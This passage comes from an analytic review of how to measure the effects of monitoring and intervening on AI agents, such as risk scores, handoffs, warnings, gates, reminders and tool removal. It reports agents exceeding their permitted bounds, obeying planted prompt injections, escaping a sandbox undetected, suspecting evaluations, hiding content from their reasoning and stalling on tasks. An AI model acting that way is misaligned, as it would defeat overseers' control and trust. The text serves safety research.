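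If recalibration changes a score of 0.9 to 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8 to 0.5, the monitor still intervenes in the same runs. Recalibration adds no new threshold rules and can't separate two runs that had the same score. It does help a team that sets its threshold in advance from known costs, because a calibrated score of 0.5 corresponds to a 50% risk.

### Changing what the monitor learns to predict

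To measure how much is lost by relying on a risk score, Zhang and colleagues found out what would have happened under each possible action by branching runs in ALFWorld, the simulated household environment. From each selected history, they let the agent continue in one branch, handed the task to an expert planner in another, and quit in a third. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, minus 0.01 per step and 0.05 for a handoff. They used the outcomes as training labels for a controller that makes one choice based only on the history, so the deployed system never has to branch.

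The main measure is regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best of the three. For every label, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the same 26 features and chose thresholds the same way. Only the last row of the table uses a different decision rule, because it combines two predictions.

| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, histories spread through the run |
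|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the handoff over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of the handoff | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Changing the label from failure to the utility of the handoff reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094 (95% interval for the reduction 0.34 to 0.50). A more detailed prediction about continuing made little difference, so most of the improvement came from information about the intervention. The advantage, $\tau$, was not the best label because there was a third action, quitting, which is best only when continuing and handing off both have negative utility. The difference between two utilities doesn't determine whether both are negative.

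Among histories with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best action was to intervene in 46% and to quit in 48%. The two groups had overlapping scores throughout this range, so a higher threshold would not have separated them. As the theory predicts, recalibration did not lower regret. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which can give neighbouring scores the same value, raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

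Badly chosen thresholds may explain some of the failure score's poor result, because each of the 26 repetitions of the main test had only four to 20 histories for choosing them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the failure score an unfair advantage by picking its thresholds from the test outcomes, its regret fell to 0.275, which is still almost three times the 0.094.

Predicting only the intervention's outcome can also do worse than predicting failure. Labels based on the expert's outcomes still beat the failure label when the expert made random moves in up to 40% of its steps. But when the expert took just two steps and stopped, predicting the utility of intervening gave a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for predicting failure and 0.106 for predicting the utility of both intervening and not intervening. A controller for a weak intervention therefore needs predictions for both actions.

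### Handing off to a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues then tested frozen controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where small agents could hand over to GPT-5.4. The controller in the last row learned from the outcomes of the different actions.

| Rule | Handed off | Quit | Succeeded | Failed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | −0.391 |
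| Act on predicted failure | 48.0% | 26.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted utility | 35.0% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 0.020 |

The controller that predicted utility handed off less often and succeeded more often than the failure-based rule. Its average utility was 0.166 higher (0.153 to 0.176), and it improved on the rule in all six repetitions. This is good evidence that the advantage holds in live use, at least for this kind of task.

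The best controller scored only 0.030 higher than quitting every task after one step, which would have scored −0.010. The gap is this small because the utility scale penalises a failure as much as it rewards a success. A team that doesn't mind failed attempts would value the rules differently. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting the right runs.

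Collecting the labels took about twice as long as letting the agents continue without branching. In a separate test with four actions, the researchers kept 92% of the gain while running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the model was least certain.

### Where a better label gains little

The same method helped much less on other benchmarks than on ALFWorld. Compared with acting on predicted failure, a controller with access to the history's features reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld but by only 0.076 on ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. The reduction was 0.029 (0.006 to 0.053) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the interval included zero (−0.020 to 0.061).

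In the last two benchmarks, the intervention had the same model work out its answer again. This may be too weak for its timing to matter, or the failure score may already indicate the right action. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the intervention always gave the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited it. The gain on HotpotQA barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.052, so the failure score probably provided most of the information needed to decide when to act there.

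The recalculation also gives an exact case in which failure probability is sufficient. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and intervening costs 0.1. With failure probability $p$, continuing is worth

$$(1-p) - 0.5p = 1 - 1.5p,$$

while intervening is always worth 0.9. The best rule is therefore to intervene whenever $p$ is above 1/15. Any gain over the failure-based rule must then come from estimating $p$ better or choosing a better threshold. The 0.127 on GSM8K is not evidence that a perfect risk score would lack anything.

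### Hard tasks and bad runs

Failure scores can also look more accurate than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the easier task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9.

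The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of these, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are attempts at the same task, so the scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor gets the last pair wrong. Its AUROC is $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, although it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at either task.

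On a real benchmark, almost all pairs compare different tasks. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that compare two runs by the same agent at the same task. Then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

In these datasets, $w$ was at most 0.07%, so raising a monitor's within-task AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. Pooled AUROC, the usual measure, thus barely reflects the ability a monitor needs to judge a particular run.

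The following results are from about 80,000 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task and model failure rate, ignoring the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First two turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First ten turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Failures were easier to recognise later in runs and in weaker agents. In another dataset covering 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. In 67,074 runs by one more capable coding model, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 through 20 turns.

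Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a second source of apparent accuracy in 3,492 runs, in which seven models had each attempted the same 500 software issues once. The share of 16 other models that failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of the run reached about 0.62. When different models were compared on the same issue, these predictors scored about 0.61, while knowing only which model was running gave 0.72. The predictors scored 0.42, worse than chance, when the generally stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, so they seem to have learned partly to recognise the model.

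The cause of a failure affects which intervention can help. Shi and Assunção recommend stopping or asking a person when an issue is too hard, switching models when the model is too weak, and retrying only when a capable model has had a bad run. In their hypothetical example, half of the issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A score based only on whether an issue is hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. But if a monitor restarts every run with a high score, each new attempt has the same 10% chance as the one it replaced, and the restart discards the work already done.

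Retries could still be useful if a monitor could identify the runs that would benefit from them. In repeated attempts by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Shi and Assunção's predictors added no measurable predictive power beyond issue difficulty and model identity, so they would be a poor way to choose which runs to retry.

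Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate an early monitor must be for stopping runs to help. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and used any saved tokens for further attempts. Stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. This result is compatible with StopLoss's savings, because a monitor can lower the cost per solved task by stopping runs on hard tasks. The two studies also used different benchmarks and measures of success.

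Knowing how difficult tasks are helps an agent decide which to attempt. With a budget of two million tokens, an agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by expected success and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in order. Difficulty can also help with handoffs, since a task that is hard for a small agent may be easy for a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues' controller used the type of household task as a feature, so it may have learned partly which tasks suit the expert. A team could use that information before the run begins, without a monitor.

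### A guarantee about false alarms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, try to give intervention rules a statistical guarantee. Their monitor combines simple conditions, such as "the tool call failed and the agent has tried this action before". Let $X_s = 1$ if the combined condition holds at step $s$, and 0 otherwise. The monitor accumulates evidence

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}}$$

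and intervenes when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much each step counts.

This works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the condition will hold, at odds that are fair if its probability is $p_0$. If the probability never exceeds $p_0$ in runs that need no intervention, the gambler can't expect to make money in those runs, and the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. If the probability does exceed $p_0$ in a share $\epsilon_0$ of these runs, the chance of a false intervention is at most $\alpha + \epsilon_0$.

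Chen and colleagues extend this argument to monitors learned from recorded runs and also bound the chance of missing a run that needs intervention. They assume that new runs that need intervention resemble the recorded runs that needed it, and that the same holds for runs that don't need it. They also assume that removing one recorded run usually changes the monitor's behavior little. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

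The guarantee limits false and missed interventions, but it doesn't cover whether intervening helps. According to an appendix, the effect of the chosen action depends on the application. In the experiment, a run counted as needing intervention if it failed without one, so the guarantee would still hold even if a handoff made every such run worse.

In a test on 120 coding tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and three of the 22 that would have succeeded, saving 34% of the tokens. The success rate among the runs it didn't stop was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for all runs without the monitor, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with so few successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

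The monitor is also slow. With the settings in this experiment, we calculate that the condition would have to hold at each of the first 73 steps before the evidence reached the threshold of 100. That delay may be acceptable if the goal is to save tokens, but it would be too long to prevent an unsafe action near the start of a run.

### When a risk score is enough

A risk score is enough when the benefit of intervening depends only on the risk and rises with it. Stopping a run often comes close to this case. If success is worth $V$, the run fails with probability $p$, and finishing it takes resources worth $c$, then continuing is worth $V(1-p) - c$, so the overseer should stop when $p$ is above $1 - c/V$. The same threshold works for every run if all runs need about the same resources to finish. Otherwise, the overseer also needs an estimate of those resources for each run.

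A tool restriction can also justify a threshold on predicted risk. If it reliably prevents the harm and the agent has no other way to cause it, the restriction lowers the risk by exactly $p$, so blocking is worthwhile whenever $p$ exceeds the loss from blocking, measured on the same scale. A warning that halved the risk after every history would also justify a threshold, set at twice the loss from warning. But warnings work only through the agent's response, which may vary a great deal between equally risky runs. The effect of a handoff also varies between such runs when some are beyond rescue.

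A team can use branched or randomised interventions to test whether a risk score is enough to decide when to intervene. It would group histories with similar risk scores and, within each group, estimate the intervention's effect separately for different kinds of history, such as those before and after the agent has obtained a token. If the intervention is worthwhile for one kind of history but not another at the same score, the team needs a monitor that predicts the intervention's effect.

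Zhang and colleagues propose a related check that compares how well a model predicts the best action from the score alone and from the score plus the rest of the history. Across 84 experimental settings, the richer controller tended to gain more when the extra information improved prediction more (correlation 0.72). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the check and the controller use the same features. But when the researchers ran the check on one agent's data and measured the gain on the other's, the correlations were still 0.56 and 0.75.

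## Whether a measured effect holds for other interventions, outcomes and models

An unbiased estimate of a warning's effect applies to one intervention, one outcome and one agent. It can be wrong if a team reuses it after rewording the warning, considering a different kind of harm or switching to a newer model.

### What a warning contains

"The effect of oversight" has a definite value only once someone specifies exactly what the agent received. Warnings, tool restrictions and clarifying questions work in different ways, and even one warning does several things at once. In the login example, the monitor's note about tokens gives the agent information, interrupts its plan and hints that somebody is watching.

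If a log doesn't record which version of an intervention the overseer used, even a perfect analysis recovers only an average over the versions. When the overseer uses version $v$ with probability $P(v \mid h)$ after history $h$, this average is

$$\sum_v P(v \mid h)\,\bigl\{E[Y(v) \mid h] - E[Y(0) \mid h]\bigr\},$$

where $Y(0)$ is the outcome without an intervention. If the company later settles on one wording, that wording's effect may be larger or smaller than this average, or have the opposite sign.

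A placebo message with no useful content separates a warning's content from the interruption. For a real message $r$ and a placebo $p$,

$$E[Y(r)] - E[Y(0)] = \{E[Y(r)] - E[Y(p)]\} + \{E[Y(p)] - E[Y(0)]\}.$$

In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message from another agent. An agent received another agent's recommendation, a placebo in the same format, or nothing. It then chose whether to check a task's prerequisites, such as an approval, before acting. Across four models and 48 pairs of tasks, the agent broke the policy in 21.4% of runs with the recommendation, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. The content therefore added about 16 percentage points to the violation rate, and receiving any message added about four.

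*Beyond End-to-End Success* shows that the size of a measured effect can depend on the comparison. In its security tasks, the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find a piece of data that it would need later. A message explaining which protocol each network service used raised the share of runs that found the data from 65.5% with a placebo to 95.4%, a gain of about 30 points. The gain over no message was only 23 points, because slightly fewer runs found the data with the placebo than with no message, though that difference may be due to chance.

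An unrelated conversation can change whether an agent checks before acting. In *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026), an agent had to open a door with a key. It inspected the key first in 14 of 48 runs, but in none of 48 runs after a short exchange about something else. The agent opened the door every time, so skipping the check did no harm in this task.

Where a warning appears can matter more than its wording. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which two harmless facts combine into a hazard. For example, a colleague asks the agent to book a client's spa session, which is in a 40 °C hot tub, but the client's record says that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. They then added one sentence stating the conflict and varied where it appeared. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking.

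| Where the sentence appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| In the user's instruction, in the user's own voice | 7.6% | 2.2% |

When the agent doesn't use reasoning, the same warning lowers the harm by 20 points in an email and by 70 in the user's instruction. Most of this gap comes from the channel, since it makes little difference whether the user quotes the colleague. The instruction also reaches the agent earlier than the email, and a user who passes on a warning may seem more concerned. A team that tests a warning in the system prompt therefore can't assume it will have the same effect when the harness attaches it to a tool result.

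### Advice and enforcement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model's predictions about the consequences of an action that an agent was considering. In the advisory setting, the agent could consult the predictor and was free to ignore its answer. In the gated setting, software checked each eligible action, blocked those that looked too risky and sent the agent feedback so that it could revise them.

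The researchers tested four agents on digital office workflows and simulated household tasks. The workflow scores run from 0 to 100. The last column counts household tasks that the agent completed and that passed every safety check.

| Agent | Setting | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
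| | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| | Gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
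| | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving predictions a stronger role doesn't steadily improve safety. That fits the household results, where the gate helped one agent a great deal and the other three did slightly or clearly worse. In the workflows, though, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It lowered completion by 0 to 8.4 points. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens per workflow (about 850,000 instead of 135,000) and 3.2 times as many per household task.

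The smaller differences may be noise. The paper gives three different values for Qwen3.5-27B's workflow safety without prediction: 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower in the advisory setting. Either the offer of advice changed its behaviour or chance can produce gaps of that size.

Advice failed partly because agents rarely used it well. They consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of workflow runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time.

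The researchers also corrupted the gate's feedback. These are the workflow scores for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback from the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain lasted when irrelevant text replaced the explanation, but only the explanation changed. The gate kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could still block the same actions. This experiment therefore suggests that the block provides most of the safety and the explanation helps the agent finish its work. Zhao and colleagues instead take the lasting gain as evidence that agents don't faithfully use what the predictions contain. The pattern didn't hold for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which became less safe and completed fewer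 tasks when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled.

### Reminders, withheld content and missing tools

A short reminder just before a harmful action can stop an agent from taking it. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 111 runs in which an agent had obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool result. The researchers restored the context to just before the harmful action and added a one-line reminder. The agent then dropped the attacker's action and continued the user's task in 52%, 47% and 20% of runs, depending on the model. Adding eight artificial tokens, optimised to produce a refusal, had the same effect in at most 24% of runs. None of the 37 runs that the researchers continued without any change recovered, so chance doesn't explain the reminder's success.

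All 111 runs had already gone wrong, so there were no safe runs that the reminder could have made unsafe. In a separate check of 32 harmless contexts, the agent still made a tool call every time and chose the same tool in 94% of cases.

The same researchers compared a reminder with two stronger interventions on runs that their monitor had flagged. This reminder quoted the suspicious passage. We pooled the published rates for six models, which cover 203 runs per row:

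| Intervention | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Reminder | 11% | 48% |
| Withhold the suspicious content | 4% | 30% |
| Stop the run | 0% | 12% |

On average, the reminder prevented most of the harm with almost no loss of work, while withholding the content was slightly safer but lost a lot of work. But on another benchmark, the reminder increased the number of successful data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from five of 15 runs to 13 of 15. Wang and colleagues think that small models treat the quoted attack as a new instruction. Withholding the content prevented all of these attacks from succeeding.

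*The Missing Boundary* (2026) is the closest controlled test of removing a tool. Its 1,200 runs covered five models and varied whether the agent had an unsafe action available, whether its information about the rules was intact, and how much pressure it was under to reach its goal. Agents exceeded their permitted bounds in 32.2% of runs with the unsafe action available and in none without it.

The violation rate was zero almost by definition, because agents without the unsafe action had no way to cross the boundary. The more useful result is that the benefit depended heavily on the rules. Removing the action prevented violations in 9.3% of runs when the rules were intact and, by our calculation from the published averages, in about 55% when they were degraded. The experimenters set these conditions in advance, so the test doesn't show how an agent reacts to losing a tool mid-task.

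### Clarifying questions

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomised whether an overseer asks the user a clarifying question mid-run and counted the unsafe actions that follow, but several have tested part of this.

Zhou and colleagues branched runs at the page where the next click would confirm the booking, and in one branch asked the agent, rather than the user, whether the action should go ahead as it stood. The question lowered harmful bookings by 5.3 points without reasoning (95% interval 2.4 to 8.5) and by 11.5 points with it (7.4 to 15.8), and reduced harmless work by less than three points. Because the question added no information, it could only prompt the agent to use information it already had. The effect was 17 to 27 points when the decisive fact was in the record on the page, but agents rarely objected when they had read the fact several screens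 earlier.

New information can have a much larger effect. In Zhu's second set of tasks, the agent didn't know how to look up a prerequisite and could learn this only from a message. Delivering that message raised safe completion by 74 points and cut violations by 10. But Zhu designed these 12 pairs of tasks so that the missing fact would be decisive, and it was supplied by another agent, whereas a real user's answer might be late, vague or wrong.

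TrajSafe is a monitor that can divert a conversation, tell a chat assistant to refuse, or steer the assistant towards asking about the user's intentions. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested it on simulated users who pursued a harmful goal over several turns.

| Assistant | Harmful conversations without TrajSafe | With TrajSafe | Turns with an intervention, harmful goals | Turns with an intervention, harmless goals |
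|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 9.9% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 0.8% | 32% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 0.8% | 27% | 5% |

Unnecessary refusals rose by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. When TrajSafe intervened in harmful conversations, it favoured diverting and probing, but Guo and colleagues tested the system only as a whole, so how much the questions contributed is unknown. The assistants also had no tools. An untrained monitor intervened in 80% of turns, yet 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's conversations were still harmful, so frequent intervention alone doesn't explain the improvement.

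An agent's questions can also have harmful effects that appear only in later runs. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before a trivial operation, such as deleting an old to-do file. The user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. When the researchers then gave agents high-stakes tasks that called for a check, the agents overgeneralised from the earlier exchange. An experiment that starts every run with an empty memory would not detect this effect.

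### What counts as an unsafe outcome

A monitor can lower the unsafe rate by stopping agents from doing their work. In the constructed example, 42% of runs end unsafely without warnings, and constant warnings lower this to 28%. A monitor that ended half of all runs before the first command would lower it further, to 21%, but only 29% of runs would then finish safely, compared with 72% under constant warnings.

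An agent can score well on safety while finishing little of its work. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, the gate blocked the actions predicted to be safe, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety while completing 4.7% of its work. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort made almost no harmful bookings (0.2%) but ran out of steps in 93% of the hazardous tasks.

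The intervention affects which runs finish, so dropping unfinished runs doesn't solve the problem. It is better to keep every run and record whether it finished safely, finished unsafely, found a safe alternative, stopped to ask, or ran out of time. Zhou and colleagues separate most of these outcomes.

An intervention's measured effect can also depend on whether success is counted per attempt or per run. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that read only their actions. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. It refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 16%. A warning that led the model to refuse more often could raise the success rate per attempt while lowering the rate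 over all runs, if it mainly prevented attempts that would have failed.

Attempts are more common than completed harms, and experimenters can count them safely, but a fall in attempts may not mean less harm. Suppose agents attempt something unsafe in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the harness blocks 80 of these attempts. If a warning prevents 40 of the attempts that the harness would have blocked, attempts fall by 40% but the number of completed harms stays at 20.

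Harm can also move to another tool. If a restriction blocks a search command in 100 runs, and the agent finds the token some other way in 30 of them, counting blocked searches overstates the benefit by almost half. Wang and colleagues found that rules written for a workplace chat tool caught 40% of planted attacks there and none in three other sets of tools, because a rule about posting to a channel doesn't cover sending an email. They didn't measure how often agents exploit this gap. To include displaced harm, a study has to measure what happened to the data or the server, whichever tool the agent used.

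An agent's final reply is a poor measure of whether it did harm. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's final reply isn't a refusal, so an agent that did harm and then refused to continue would count as safe. By this measure, their monitor with reminders cut the attack success rate from 84% to 25% on one benchmark.

### Harms that almost never happen

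We calculate that an experimenter would need about 470,000 runs per arm to detect that an intervention halves a 0.01% risk, compared with 4,700 for a 1% risk. Even if no failures occur in 600 independent runs with the intervention, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

When an experiment uses tasks that provoke a harm more often than ordinary tasks do, the experimenters need a reason to think that the measured effect carries over to ordinary tasks. A reduction of 20 percentage points can't carry over to runs with a 0.01% risk, but a relative reduction, such as halving the risk, might. Carryover is most doubtful when the harm has a different cause in ordinary tasks, such as an unusual server fault instead of a planted temptation.

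### The same message, a different model

*Beyond End-to-End Success* provides the clearest evidence that an effect measured on one model may not hold for another. Its researchers repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same tasks, messages and timing. The message that had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash by 30 points reduced the share of Gemini 3.7 Flash runs that found the data, from 98.9% with the placebo to 79.1%. A drop this large is very unlikely to occur by chance ($p = 0.00004$), but the study doesn't identify its cause.

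The newer model also failed at a later stage, often after it had found the data. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished the task in 98% of the runs that found the data, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 36%. A team that had used finding the data as a proxy for finishing the task would have had to drop that proxy as well when it switched to the newer model.

The critic in Vasudev et al. and the reviewer in Sawarni et al. also affected some agents much more than others. Some differences between models may arise because the models received different interventions. Zhu's four models received different mixes of recommendations to check first or act at once, and the differences in their violations largely followed the differences in mix.

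How much an effect appears to vary between models also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to each model's baseline rate. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, stating the hazard in the user's instruction lowered harmful bookings by 16 to 81 percentage points across ten configurations of general-purpose models. We calculate that the relative reduction was between 71% and 97%. The relative reduction varies much less, so it would be a better first guess for another general-purpose model. It would still have been wrong for two agents trained specifically to operate computers, one of which made 13% fewer harmful bookings while the other made slightly more.

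### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave well because it thinks somebody is evaluating it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model acted on the thought, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

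Random assignment doesn't remove the bias that arises when agents suspect a test, because the suspicion is present in both arms. Suppose an agent that suspects a test acts unsafely in 5% of runs, with or without a warning, while an unsuspecting agent does so in 40% of runs without a warning and 20% with one. If the agent is suspicious in 96% of test runs, the warning reduces the measured rate of unsafe runs by 0.8 percentage points. If it is suspicious in only 10% of ordinary runs, the warning reduces the rate there by 18 points, and a team relying on the test might discard a useful warning.

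Tests can also overstate a warning's effect. If the warning works in tests by making the agent suspect an evaluation, it may do little for an agent that has seen it in many ordinary tasks. An experimenter could measure this part of the effect by adding an arm in which the agent learns only that someone is recording the session. Comparing that arm with a neutral placebo gives the effect of being watched, and comparing it with a full warning that includes the same notice gives the effect of the advice.

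Reading an agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, reports that many of the properties that help overseers monitor agents are weakening. 凤凰网科技 gives two examples. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. GPT-6 Astra can also solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one.

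### When an effect carries over

If the blips in a new setting are the same as in the old one, the average effect there is

$$\sum_h b(h;\pi)\,P_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}(h)$ is the share of decision points with history $h$ in the new setting. In the earlier variant of the constructed example, where the second warning's effect was −15 or −5 points depending on the credentials file, the average for a more cautious agent that opens the file in only 20% of runs would be −7 points.

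This calculation is valid only if both settings use the same version of the intervention, delivered through the same channel, with the same continuation and the same definition of harm. The experiment must also have covered the kinds of history that occur in the new setting, and the recorded history must contain everything that both changes the effect and differs between the two settings.

The last assumption is plausible when the same model moves to a new mix of similar tasks, since a team can record the type of task, the tools and the errors so far. It is much harder to defend for a new model, because training may change how the model responds to a warning after the same history, and reweighting the old runs cannot detect that change. The assumption is also doubtful when an agent moves from tests to live use, if it can tell the two apart.

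The safest course for a new model is to run a new experiment. A large effect can be detected with a fairly small one, about 180 runs per arm for an effect of 14 percentage points. Detecting that such an effect had halved would take about 750 runs per arm, even if the team knew the old effect exactly.
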